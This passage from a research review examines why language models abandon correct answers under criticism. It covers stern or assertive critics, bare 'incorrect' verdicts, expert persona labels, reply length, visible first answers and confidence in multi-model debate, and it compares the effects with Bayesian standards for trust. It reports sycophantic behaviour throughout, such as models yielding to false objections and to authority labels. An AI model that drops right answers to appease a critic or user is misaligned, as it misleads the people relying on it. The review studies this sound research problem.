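Models abandoned three quarters of their right answers when told only "The answer should be C", compared with about a sixth when the same bare answer came in formal wording. The first wording was also more persuasive than a formal challenge with a complete argument.

This counts against a simple authority effect, but it doesn't show that informality persuades. The formal prompt presents the answer as something to evaluate and reminds the model of its earlier analysis, while the casual prompt states what the answer should be without requesting an evaluation. The two casual challenges are closer in register, and the one with "Are you sure?" and "I think" produced far fewer false flips than the flat assertion. Stated confidence therefore seems to matter more than formality,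 which agrees with Ni's finding that a blunt note misled a model more often than a hedged one.

The assertive challenge also produced the most corrections, so how much it harms accuracy depends on how accurate the model already is. At the rates in the table, a model that starts at 80% accuracy and is challenged on every question would end at about 73% after the formal bare answer and at 38% after "The answer should be C". Those rates come from questions on which models disagreed, which are probably harder than average, so the actual drop might be smaller. The ranking still matters for critique loops, because most start with a model that is right more than half the time.

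The arguments themselves did have some effect on the models. Kim and Khashabi had a separate model grade both sides' reasoning in 319 of the formal challenges. On average, the challenge's reasoning scored slightly higher than the original's when the challenge succeeded, and lower when it failed.

The side-by-side condition uses the same argument as the full formal challenge, but the model compares the two answers as a judge instead of receiving the challenge as a reply to its own answer. Seven of the eight models, all except GPT-4o mini, adopted the challenger's answer less often as a judge. Presenting the argument as a reply seems to put pressure on a model even when the wording stays the same.

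### Telling a model that it was wrong

A stern tone usually implies that the listener has made a mistake. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, Chang and Geng (2026), who also wrote *RAudit*, tested what happens when the critic says this outright. The questions are again causal stories with traps. Some prompts told the model that it had misjudged the story, others gave it a critique of its reasoning, and some did both. The critiques in the table came from a model that had no access to the right answer.

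| What the model received | GPT-4 Turbo corrections | GPT-4 Turbo false flips | GPT-5.2 corrections | GPT-5.2 false flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 53.5% | 6.1% | 93.8% | 0.0% |
| "Incorrect", no critique | 81.8% | 30.6% | 84.5% | 30.0% |
| Causal critique only | 55.9% | 0.0% | 93.1% | 0.0% |
| Causal critique and "incorrect" | 84.7% | 10.2% | 91.4% | 27.1% |

Both models abandoned about 30% of their right answers when given the unexplained verdict, but none when given the critique without the verdict. For GPT-5.2, adding the verdict to the critique slightly reduced corrections and raised the share of right answers it abandoned from zero to 27.1%.

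The verdict also raised GPT-4 Turbo's correction rate by 28.8 points, which makes its effect on that model harder to judge. But GPT-4 Turbo got 87.5% of the full question set right at the first attempt, so adding the verdict would correct 3.6 more answers in every 100 and spoil 8.9 more.

These false-flip rates come from only about 49 right answers per condition. The 10.2% rate represents five false flips, and zero out of 49 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. GPT-5.2's failure rate also changed between runs, from 3.7% of the questions in February 2026 to about 99% in April, with the same prompt and scoring. Chang and Geng suspect a change in the service behind the model and compare results only within a run.

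"You were incorrect" is technically content, since it makes a claim about the answer, but it gives no reason. A developer can introduce it by accident with a critique request that assumes a fault, like the first one in Constitutional AI. An experimenter who compares a harsh critic with a mild one needs to check that both give the same verdict. Otherwise, the harsh critic may produce more false flips just because it calls more answers wrong.

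### "Are you sure?" and the length of the reply

Researchers challenged models without giving reasons well before they tried to separate tone from content. The best-known example is the FlipFlop experiment by Laban and colleagues, first released in 2023. According to Kim and Khashabi's summary, accuracy always fell after a challenge that disagreed with the model but made no specific point. Because of results like this, "Are you sure?" became known as a test of sycophancy.

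Lee (2026) found in *Room to Reconsider* that the result can depend on how much a model may write before settling on its second answer. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions and then received the same challenge each time: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The Qwen models could write at most 96 tokens (word fragments) in reply in the short condition and 1,024 in the long condition.

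Limiting the models to short replies mostly kept them from finding their mistakes. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, Qwen3-4B lost 1.3 points of accuracy after the challenge with short replies, a change small enough to be noise, and gained 5.7 points with long ones. Its false-flip rate rose from 8.4% to 13.6% with long replies, but its correction rate rose much more, from 12.3% to 43.2%. Qwen3-8B went from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 3.8. On school science questions, Qwen3-4B's false-flip rate was 3.6% in both conditions, while its correction rate more than doubled with long replies.

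Reply length therefore affects the results of a tone experiment. If an experimenter cuts replies short, a firm critic may look harmful because the reviser has no room to work out whether the criticism is right. A training loop built around quick revisions could have the same problem. But Lee did not vary tone, so we can't tell from this experiment whether longer replies would also shrink the gap between a stern critic and a polite one.

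Models still abandoned correct answers when they had more room to reason. With long replies, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the correct answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90%. Telling models not to change an answer without a reason made almost no difference. In a test with short replies, the false-flip rate fell from 7.9% to 7.3%.

Lee also looked for a common cause of false flips and corrections inside the models by training a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to predict which of its initially wrong answers it would correct. With short replies, the classifier also helped to predict which right answers the model would abandon. With long replies, it did not improve predictions beyond what the model's initial confidence already provided. A model limited to short replies seems to have something like a general tendency to switch answers. When Lee adjusted Qwen3-4B's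 internal activity to remove that tendency, in a test that allowed no reasoning, false flips disappeared but corrections also fell from 13.8% to 1.5%.

This may explain why the stern preamble in *RAudit* raised both rates in Llama and Claude. The tone may have made the models more ready to switch without changing how they evaluated the critique. The link is a guess, because the two experiments used different models and different challenges.

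The wording of a model's reply is a poor measure of whether it has given in to criticism, which can only be judged by comparing its first and second answers. OLMo-2 7B opened about 80% of its long replies on MMLU with a concession such as "You're right", yet it kept about 80% of its correct answers. Kim and Khashabi noticed the opposite in their newer models, which seldom apologized but altered or dropped their original reasoning to fit the user's answer.

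### Does capability protect a model?

In *RAudit*, a stern tone hurt GPT-3.5 the most and had almost no effect on GPT-4o, which might suggest that better models are less affected by tone. GPT-4o still often gave way to the auditor, though. It abandoned 27.7% of its correct answers on the causal questions, a higher rate than Claude, Gemini or Llama when graded by the same judge.

The results from Kim and Khashabi are easier to compare because they include three sizes of one model. When told "The answer should be C", GPT-4.1 abandoned 46.6% of its right answers, GPT-4.1 mini 59.7% and GPT-4.1 nano 88.3%. Size seems to help within that family, but Llama 3.3 70B abandoned 97.5%, more than GPT-4.1 nano, so how a developer trains a model may matter as much as how capable it is.

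Chang and Geng argue that greater capability makes models more likely to abandon right answers when questioned. When they asked "Are you sure?" about 20 right answers per model, GPT-5.2 abandoned four (20%), GPT-4 Turbo one (5%), and the four other models none. In their later run, with about 49 right answers, GPT-5.2 abandoned none after the same question. This evidence is too thin and inconsistent to establish a trend.

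*Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models. It describes a critic for coding agents, which are models that carry out long programming tasks by editing files and running commands. The critic watches the agent work and sends it notes that identify a problem, cite evidence for it and describe how to check the fix. The researchers tested the critic with four open models, including Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They counted how often an agent with the notes solved a task it had never solved alone, and how often it failed a task it had always solved alone.

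The stronger agents had higher rates of both rescues and regressions. Each rate is a share of the relevant tasks, so the stronger agents did not regress more just because they had more solved tasks to lose. Some regressions are probably chance, since an agent can fail a task it solved in every earlier run. Mei and colleagues suggest that stronger models may act on feedback more readily, which would increase the effect of both good and bad notes.

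This need not conflict with the result for GPT-4o. A capable model might ignore a stern preamble but still follow a specific, plausible instruction that is mistaken. If so, filtering out bad criticism would protect it more than softening the critic's tone. Mei and colleagues tested such a filter. Before a note reached the agent, a second call to the critic model checked whether the evidence supported it, and a similar check decided when a problem counted as solved. With both checks, the critic raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, by 7.9 percentage points, compared with 2.6 without them.

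The notes in *Opera* all follow the same format, so the experiment cannot show whether a blunter note would have caused more regressions. A direct test would be to send these agents the same correct and incorrect notes in two tones and count the rescues and regressions separately for each tone.

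## When trusting a critic is warranted, and what the critic's label adds

A reviser may be right to yield more readily to a confident critic, depending on how often the critic is correct. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how far an objection should lower the reviser's confidence in its answer.

### How far an objection should move a reviser

Suppose that 80% of a model's first answers are right, and that a critic objects to 90% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 200 are wrong and draw 180 objections, while 800 are right and draw 240. By Bayes' rule,

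P(wrong | objection) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 43%.

The objection raises the chance of error from 20% to 43%, but the answer is still more likely to be right than wrong. The lack of an objection is also evidence that an answer is right, since only 20 of the 580 answers that draw no objection are wrong.

The same calculation is simpler with odds. Before the objection, the odds of an error are 1 to 4. The critic objects three times as often to wrong answers as to right ones. Multiplying the odds by this factor of 3, called the likelihood ratio, gives 3 to 4.

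Now suppose some objections sound confident and others tentative. The table compares a critic whose tone tracks its accuracy with one whose tone is unrelated to its accuracy. Both make the same 420 objections.

| Critic's tone | Objection | Wrong answers | Right answers | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks accuracy | Confident | 120 | 40 | 75% |
| Tracks accuracy | Tentative | 60 | 200 | 23% |
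| Unrelated to accuracy | Confident | 120 | 160 | 43% |
| Unrelated to accuracy | Tentative | 60 | 80 | 43% |

A reviser should take the first critic's confident objections seriously and nearly ignore its tentative ones, but it should ignore the second critic's tone. Suppose each question has only two possible answers, so that switching always fixes an error. A reviser that starts at 80% accuracy and switches after every confident objection then rises to 88% with the first critic but falls to 76% with the second.

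This is another form of the break-even rule for revisions. On two-option questions, switching answers raises expected accuracy when the likelihood ratio exceeds *A*/(1 − *A*), which is 4 when accuracy *A* is 80%. The first critic's confident objections have a ratio of 12, and the second critic's have a ratio of 3. With more options, the threshold is higher because the critic's alternative may also be wrong.

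Whether an objection warrants trust also depends on how sure the reviser was of its answer to that question. After a confident objection from the first critic, the chance that the answer is wrong should be 92% if the reviser was 50% sure of it, but only 39% if it was 95% sure.

Like tone, an authority label such as "expert" is evidence only if critics with that label are right more often than critics without it. If a developer writes "you are a senior reviewer" into every critic's prompt, the label is useless as evidence.

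### Checking the reason

A reviser that can check the fault a critic names needs to know much less about the critic. Suppose its check confirms 90% of the objections to wrong answers and 10% of the objections to right ones. Of the 420 objections, 186 pass, and 162 of those concern real errors. The answer therefore has an 87% chance of being wrong if the objection passes and an 8% chance if it fails.

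A calibrated critic's tone still helps a little when the reviser's check is imperfect, but neither tone nor standing would add information to a perfect check. The calculation also assumes that the reviser doesn't repeat its original mistake while checking. A model that computed 7 × 8 as 54, for example, may do so again and reject a correct objection.

### Opposing advice and a visible first answer

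A large change of mind can be rational, so the size of the change alone does not measure sycophancy. *BASIL*, a framework from 2025, therefore measures both how far a user's opinion moves a model's stated probabilities and whether it moves them further from what Bayes' rule requires.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, applied the Bayesian standard to advice that one model receives from another. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, 2,000 two-option questions about the latitude of cities. They measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options, adjusted to match its actual accuracy.

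The model then received a second prompt with advice attributed to another model, which agreed, disagreed or gave no answer. The prompt stated the adviser's accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The researchers invented the adviser, so they could set both its answer and its stated accuracy.

The second prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". A language model can access an earlier exchange only through the text in its prompt, so the model had no access to its first answer when it was hidden, although the researchers knew both the answer and the model's confidence in it. Researchers could not run this experiment on people, who would remember their answers. The hidden condition shows how the model responds to advice alone, and the difference between the two conditions shows the effect of seeing its own answer.

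The table gives the model's final confidence in its first answer minus the confidence that Bayes' rule would give, in percentage points.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.1 | +21.0 |
| Agrees | +5.1 | +9.0 |
| Disagrees | −30.0 | +8.6 |

When the model's answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered its confidence on average 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, compared with 1.1 times for the increase after supporting advice. For example, a model that is 80% sure should fall to 63% when an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. A drop 2.58 times as large would leave it at about 37%, and it would switch answers.

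Gemma even followed advice that carried no information. An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-option question is no better than a coin toss, so a reviser should switch only if it was initially less than 50% sure. Gemma switched more often than not unless its confidence was above about 77%. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, the thresholds were 92% and 96%, when they should have been 60% and 70%. Gemma did correctly defer more to advisers with higher stated accuracy.

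The model was more likely to keep its answer when it could see it. After opposing advice, it changed its answer 85% of the time when the answer was hidden and 39% of the time when it was visible. Copying alone does not explain this, because when the researchers displayed a wrong first answer to a very easy question, the model abandoned it in about three quarters of cases. The effect also disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model.

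The model still overreacted to disagreement when it could see its earlier answer. After Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the boost from seeing the answer, opposing advice had twice the effect it should have had. The boost and the overreaction partly cancelled, leaving the model slightly too sure of itself. A reviser that can see its own draft therefore has some protection against overreacting to a critic, but this would probably be lost in a loop that presents the draft to a fresh model as someone else's work.

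GPT-4o showed both biases. OpenAI's o1-preview also tended to keep visible answers, but the researchers could not measure its confidence, and a small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all. These models are now several generations old. The advice also consisted of only a letter and an accuracy figure, without any reasoning the reviser could check.

### Adding a critic's view or replacing one's own

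*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports a similar imbalance in newer open models, which received a proposed answer along with the problem. Under Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the final answer are the model's original log-odds plus a term for the new evidence. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* adds a weight *w* to the original view:

final log-odds = *w* × original log-odds + evidence.

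A Bayesian reviser has *w* = 1. On arithmetic problems, the nine models the researchers measured had weights between 0.20 and 0.65. At a weight of 0.4, a model that initially favours one answer over another by 9 to 1 behaves as if its initial preference were only about 2.4 to 1.

The weight on a model's original preference was also lower, in every model, when the proposed answer came from a tool than when a user stated it. For Gemma 4 E4B, a small model, the weight was 0.60 with a user and 0.00 with a tool, so the tool's output completely displaced the original preference.

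A user could gain some of this authority by mentioning a calculator. All nine models accepted a wrong number more often after "my calculator showed" than after "I believe the answer is", with a median difference of 17.6 percentage points. In eight of them, the acceptance rate for a hedged report fell in between. Some difference is reasonable because a calculator is usually more reliable than a belief, but a user can claim to have used a calculator without having done so.

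A weight of zero resembles what the philosopher Joseph Raz meant by authority. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argued that an authority's directive replaces a person's own reasons instead of being added to them. He considered this legitimate when people would do better at what they already have reason to do by following the authority than by relying on their own judgement. Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) extended the account from action to belief.

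A weak reviser with a reliable critic can meet Raz's condition, as when a model that is right half the time follows a critic that is right 80% of the time. This warranted trust looks the same as deference in a single revision, but it should weaken when the critic becomes less reliable or the reviser more competent, whereas deference persists as long as the label or the tone stays the same.

Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, has objected that people who set aside all their own reasons can no longer recognise when an expert says something outrageous. The objection applies to revisers too. A model that has learned that 7 × 13 = 91 should still use that fact when an expert critic calls 91 prime. Bayes' rule allows this because it combines the critic's view with the information the reviser already has.

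### Endorsements from novices and experts

When a model changes its answer after an expert objects, the expert label may not be the cause. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) separates three possible causes. The model might have changed its answer anyway on a second attempt, or it might react to any disagreement, or to the expert label in particular.

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 open models multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine, each followed by a line such as "A [persona] thinks the answer is [X]". The persona label had four levels, which for medicine ran from a first-year student to a board-certified physician. Each persona endorsed the right answer in one version of the question and a wrong answer in another, without giving a reason.

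The table shows how the accuracy of an 8B version of DeepSeek-R1 changed on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Without an endorsement, the model answered 54.3% correctly.

| Endorser | Right answer endorsed | Wrong answer endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 points | −3.3 points |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 points | −9.3 points |
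| Board-certified physician | +38.1 points | −35.6 points |

Most of the effect comes from the step up to the most authoritative label. When a critic labeled as a first-year student supported the right answer, accuracy fell, as if the support were evidence against that answer. Two Gemma models reacted the same way.

A model that gets little more than half of medical questions right should usually follow a physician. According to the table, trusting the physician label raises this model's accuracy as long as the endorsement is right more than about 48% of the time. A real physician would easily exceed that rate, but a critic that a developer has told to play a physician might not.

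Wrong endorsements from experts could also make models more certain. Mammen and colleagues measured this with entropy, which falls as a model concentrates its probability on fewer options. The DeepSeek model's entropy fell by 0.26 when the physician endorsed a wrong answer, but rose by 0.13 when the first-year student did. In a critique loop, an expert label could therefore produce errors that a filter for low-confidence answers would miss.

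The experiment has some weaknesses. The researchers read the models' probabilities for the answer letters directly, without letting them reason first. Two of the four reasoning models scored under 30% on MedQA this way, so the results can't show whether reasoning protects a model from misleading experts. The extra line also had effects unrelated to authority. On the algebra questions, a high-school student's endorsement of a wrong answer raised Qwen 2.5 14B's accuracy by 18.5 points.

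The researchers also found a link between labels and style. They compared a model's internal activity when it read unlabeled correct answers in a professor's style and in a high-school student's style. When they subtracted the difference from the model's activity, misleading endorsements with expert labels did less damage. This suggests that models represent an expert's style and an expert's title in a similar way, so a critic that writes like an expert may gain some of the label's influence without having the label.

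A follow-up paper, *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026), traces the effect in three small models to a late stage of processing, where misleading hints weakened the internal representation of the correct answer. Hints from more senior sources weakened it further. Step-by-step reasoning only partly restored it.

These endorsements arrived with the question, so the models had no earlier answer to revise. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) tested objections to an answer the model had already given, coming from a neutral user, an assertive user or a field expert. Models generally yielded more as the objector's standing rose. In Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen 2.5 32B, expertise increased yielding even where the model was certain, while in GPT-5.4 it changed only how steeply yielding increased with the model's uncertainty. GPT-5.4's pattern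 is closer to warranted trust, since an expert's opinion should matter most when the model doesn't know the answer.

Authority can also backfire, depending on the claim. In *Confident but Conflicted* (2026), four models became somewhat more favourable to clearly false claims when these were attributed to more prestigious sources, up to the World Health Organization. But when the claims were absolutist, the models moved further against them as the source became more authoritative.

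### Human experts, friends and other models

An AI critic appears to influence models less than a human expert does. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three datasets. They told the models that a group had agreed on an answer, and described the group as one to nine friends, human experts or other language models. The group was right about half the time, whatever its label.

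The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when nine respondents had all endorsed it. StrategyQA tests multi-step reasoning, and ETHICS tests moral judgement.

| Dataset | Nine human experts | Nine other models |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| StrategyQA | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| ETHICS | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Friends had about as much influence as other language models. The models got 10% to 12% of the BoolQ questions wrong with no group, so not all of these errors resulted from following the group. Compared with that baseline, nine wrong language models raised the error rate by only about 5 percentage points, and nine wrong experts raised it by about 25.

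The researchers also measured how far groups giving a wrong answer shifted the log-odds of Llama 3.3 70B's answers to BoolQ. Nine experts moved them by 7.97 toward the wrong answer, compared with 3.70 for nine language models and 2.31 for nine friends. A shift of 7.97 multiplies the odds by about 2,900, but a Bayesian would make the same shift after hearing the same answer from nine independent experts who are each right only about 71% of the time. The corresponding accuracy for the language models is about 60%.

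The experiment shows that the model treats the expert label as real evidence and perhaps also treats the nine opinions as independent. It doesn't show that the model overrates experts, because these levels of trust are modest. In a critique loop, however, the expert label may come from a prompt, and nine critics may be copies of one model that make the same mistakes, so both assumptions can be wrong.

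In a second experiment, the models were shown one human and one language model that disagreed. They seldom changed their original answer (7% to 13% of cases when the human was an expert). When they did change, they sided with the expert 91% of the time on BoolQ, 95% on StrategyQA and 81% on ETHICS. When the human was a friend, they sided with the friend only 28% to 40% of the time. The expert label therefore has a much stronger effect than just presenting the source as human.

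### A model's own work and another model's

When the same model writes the critique and the revision, a bias toward its own work could make it too protective of its drafts or too trusting of its own criticism. The experiments mostly test the first possibility.

In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) tested whether models resist valid corrections to their own drafts. They used instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word. For each of 85 drafts that broke an instruction, they found an edit that fixed the fault without breaking anything else. They offered the edit both to the model that wrote the draft, within the same conversation, and to a model from another family that saw the draft without the conversation history.

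Models rejected 15.3% of the valid edits to their own drafts and 20.4% of the valid edits to other models' drafts. This 5.1-point difference could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 12.9 points lower for models' own drafts to 2.7 points higher. The comparison also mixes authorship with strictness, because some models rejected far more edits than others regardless of which model wrote the draft. In 38 of the 39 rejections of edits to their own drafts, models cited a supposed flaw in the edit, and in the remaining one the model said it preferred the original.

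This seems to conflict with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that models stick to answers they can see they gave. But Guey and Bougault gave the model a specific edit that it could compare with the instruction, whereas the advice in Kumaran and colleagues' latitude questions was only a letter. Models may change their own answers more readily when they can check the correction, although the two experiments also used different models.

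*Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026) tested labels alone by showing models the same answer and attributing it either to the model itself or to another assistant. Across 40 model versions, the answer scored 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when labeled as the model's own. In a separate test, 34 versions corrected every wrong answer under both labels. Either the label has no effect on correction or the errors were too easy to reveal one.

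Where a text appears in the conversation can affect a model's judgement of it more than a stated author does. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models judged an action more favourably when it appeared in their own earlier turn, while telling them that they had written it made little difference by itself.

All three experiments varied the apparent author of the work under review, not the author of the criticism, so they can't show whether a reviser yields more to criticism it believes it wrote itself.

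### Checks that models can make but do not use

Checking a critic's reason can replace trust only if the reviser acts on the result, and models often don't. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* includes logic puzzles in which a model can test a proposed solution against a list of conditions. When asked only to judge a proposed solution, the models could correctly reject it. But when they had to solve the puzzle and received the same solution as advice, they adopted between 93% and 100% of the solutions they had rejected.

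*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) found a similar gap with statistics. Six models read a workplace discussion in which four sources gave conflicting estimates, and one source sometimes supported its figure with an impossibly narrow margin of error. When the models reviewed that claim alone in a business scenario, they spotted the problem at least 95% of the time. In the discussion, across three subject areas, the impossible statistics increased the source's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did. Even when a model questioned the figures in its reasoning, it still usually endorsed the source.

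Pradhan and Goley distinguish vigilance about who is speaking from vigilance about what they say. The models had some of both, but in the discussion they relied on whether the source sounded methodical. In a critique loop, a reviser might likewise accept a false objection because it cites a line number and uses technical terms.

The paper concludes that giving the models a checklist of the exact statistical tests made them more sceptical of valid and impossible statistics alike, but its figures are a little more encouraging for some models. On a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means following the source in question, the checklist lowered GPT-5.4's reliance on impossible statistics by 0.22 and on valid ones by only 0.04. It increased Qwen 32B's reliance on both.

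Seeing the relevant facts doesn't always protect a model from misleading advice either. Satla and Nagaraj asked models to navigate to the highest reward on 96 maps. Even when the models could see the full map and all the rewards, misleading directions lowered Command A's success rate by 18.75 percentage points and GPT-4.1 mini's by 13.54, compared with no directions.

These results are a reason to check criticism separately in a critique loop before the reviser sees it, as *Opera* does with its filter for coding agents. A model that can identify a false objection when judging it in isolation may still follow it when given it as feedback on its own work.

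## Confidence among debating models

Models in a debate criticise each other, and each has its own answer to defend, whereas a critic that comments on another model's draft usually has none. Researchers use "debate" for two procedures. In judged debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed for training models, the models compete before a judge. In peer debate, often called multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question, read and criticise one another's answers, and revise their own. After a few rounds, a vote or a similar rule picks the final answer.

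A model can win a debate by sounding confident, even when it is wrong. If a judge decides the debate, the model only has to persuade the judge, since its rival has no reason to give in. In peer debate, it has to persuade the other models, and each one that gives in makes the answer look better supported. Peer debate mostly happens within a conversation and doesn't change the models' weights.

### Forceful arguments before judges and peers

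*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) came close to testing how assertive wording affects a judge. It used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One copy of a model received the correct answer and explained it neutrally. A second copy received a false answer and had to defend it forcefully, without any hint of doubt. A third copy judged which answer was right and rated its own confidence. Across five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the judge sometimes chose the false answer, and it was often confident in that choice.

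The researchers weighted each verdict by the judge's confidence, so that confident mistakes count for more. Suppose a judge gets 2 questions out of 10 wrong, and its confidence is 0.9 when wrong and 0.5 when right. Its unweighted error rate is 20%, but its weighted rate is 1.8/5.8, or 31%.

The experiment can't separate the effect of tone from the effect of the claim, because the forceful model always argued for the false answer. The judges might have believed some of these misconceptions even in neutral wording. Separating the two effects would also require testing false answers argued neutrally and true answers argued forcefully. Agarwal and Khanna varied the length of the arguments from 30 to 300 words, and most judges were least prone to confident mistakes when the arguments were 90 to 120 words long.

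Peer debate also makes it hard to separate the effect of tone from that of reasoning ability. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, debated questions about cause and effect. Qwen3 criticised its partner more directly, and its debate turns scored as more negative on an automatic measure of sentiment (−0.239, compared with 0.015 for DeepSeek-R1). *CRAwDAD* observes that Qwen3's answers would look more persuasive to a non-expert even when they were wrong. But Qwen3 also reasoned better, so its success in debate doesn't show that blunt language helped. When the two models disagreed at first, debate improved answers far more often than it worsened them.

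In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), small teams of models solved logic puzzles about who is lying. The models' reasoning ability and the diversity of the team mattered most, and letting the models see one another's confidence helped little. Valid reasoning was the best predictor of improvement, which favours the content view. However, pressure from a majority discouraged models from correcting mistakes independently.

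### Both sides expect to win

A debater's confidence helps others only if it reflects something about the debate. Prasad and Nguyen (2025) tested this in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, using ten models in three-round debates on policy motions. After each speech, models privately bet between 0 and 100 on their chance of winning. Only one side can win, so well-calibrated debaters' bets should average 50 across the two sides.

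| Debaters | Average opening bet | Average closing bet | Debates in which both sides ended above 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9 | 83.3 | 61.7% |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
| Two copies, told that their chance is exactly 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 | 0% |
| Two copies, with bets visible to both | 63.5 | 74.2 | 33.3% |

The models were overconfident before they had read any opposing argument, and reading the opponent's case made them more confident. Their bets hardly changed when they were made public. Telling the models the true odds reduced their overconfidence much more, although their confidence still rose gradually over the debate.

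These bets are about winning the debate, and policy motions have no established correct answers. A model that has just written a one-sided speech may also be a poor judge of it, as a human advocate might be. In an earlier study that Prasad and Nguyen cite, college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average, though their estimates varied far more than the models' did.

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) compared models' confidence with their correctness. Three copies of GPT-5.5, acting as a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, had to decide whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. They judged the claim independently in the first round, then read one another's arguments and judged it again in the second. Confidence in the second round had a correlation of 0.69 with confidence in the first, but only 0.10 with correctness.

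The first correlation is not a problem in itself. The agents all had the same evidence, and their second-round arguments added little new, so they had little reason to change their confidence. The weak link between confidence and correctness matters more. Verdicts with a stated confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 62.9% of the time, while those at 0.9 or above were right only about 58% of the time. Debate made confidence slightly more informative. The chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one rose from 53.5% to 60.6%, where 50% would mean no information.

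Ji also measured hedging in 3,000 of the agents' written arguments and found almost no correlation with correctness (−0.03) or with the agents' stated confidence (−0.01). Giving less weight to tentative arguments would therefore not have helped a peer in this panel.

### Showing confidence to the other debaters

Developers can replace vague verbal cues with numerical confidence scores. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, Lin and Hooi (2025) attached a score from 0 to 100 to each debater's answer. They either computed the score from the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer or had the model state it. In some runs they calibrated the scores first, using methods such as Platt scaling, which uses separate questions to fit a curve that converts raw scores into estimated chances of being right.

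The table gives the accuracy of debates between GPT-4o mini and Phi-4, a small Microsoft model. Big-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and BIGGSM consists of maths problems with long calculations.

| Confidence shown | Big-Bench Hard | MMLU | BIGGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 80.5% | 69.3% |
| From probabilities, raw | 77.8% | 80.1% | 69.4% |
| From probabilities, calibrated | 77.7% | 83.5% | 74.7% |
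| Self-reported, raw | 76.0% | 82.9% | 70.8% |
| Self-reported, calibrated | 78.1% | 83.4% | 73.0% |

Showing confidence usually helped, and calibration helped further on MMLU and BIGGSM. But on BIGGSM, Phi-4 scored 76.0% on its own, higher than in any of these debates.

Lin and Hooi also looked at cases where one debater was right, the other was wrong and their confidence scores differed. On MMLU, the correct model had the higher raw probability score in 129 of 212 cases (61%) before any debate, but in only 27 of 99 (27%) after one round. At that point, trusting the more confident debater would have been worse than picking one at random. With calibrated scores, the correct model scored higher in 67% of cases before the debate and 57% after one round. They had fitted the calibration only to pre-debate answers, which may partly explain the decline.

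Two features of the design make the benefit hard to interpret. When scores were available, the system took its final answer from the more confident debater, but without scores it broke ties at random. This selection rule can't explain the whole gain, because each model's own final answers also improved. On MMLU, calibrated probability scores raised GPT-4o mini from 80.6% to 83.3% and Phi-4 from 80.4% to 82.7%. The prompt also included an instruction to pay special attention to the scores because they "reflect the reliability and conviction of each debater", so the experiment doesn't show how much weight models would give to confidence without that instruction.

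Calibration also changed only the score, not the wording, so a debater could write "the answer is clearly B" next to a calibrated score of 55. Lin and Hooi did not test whether the other model would follow the wording or the score.

Agreement between debaters creates another problem. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, studied how to combine the confidence of two models after a debate. If two models are independent, each is right 80% of the time and they give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, the chance that the answer is right is

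0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 94%.

But models that have read each other's reasoning are not independent, and one may have adopted the other's argument. Elahi and colleagues found that this formula made the combined confidence too high, so they multiplied the combined log-odds by a discount between 0 and 1, fitted on separate data. With a discount of 0.5, the 94% in the example returns to 80%, as if the second model had added nothing. A training pipeline that keeps only answers on which debaters confidently agree would need a similar correction, or it would overrate answers that one model had persuaded the other to accept.

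### Training models to state and use confidence

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, trained debating models to state better-calibrated confidence and to use each other's stated confidence. They started from a theoretical result by Choi and colleagues about debates among copies of one model. If each copy treats every answer it reads as one vote and updates its beliefs accordingly, its belief in the correct answer stays the same on average from round to round, so debate neither helps nor hurts.

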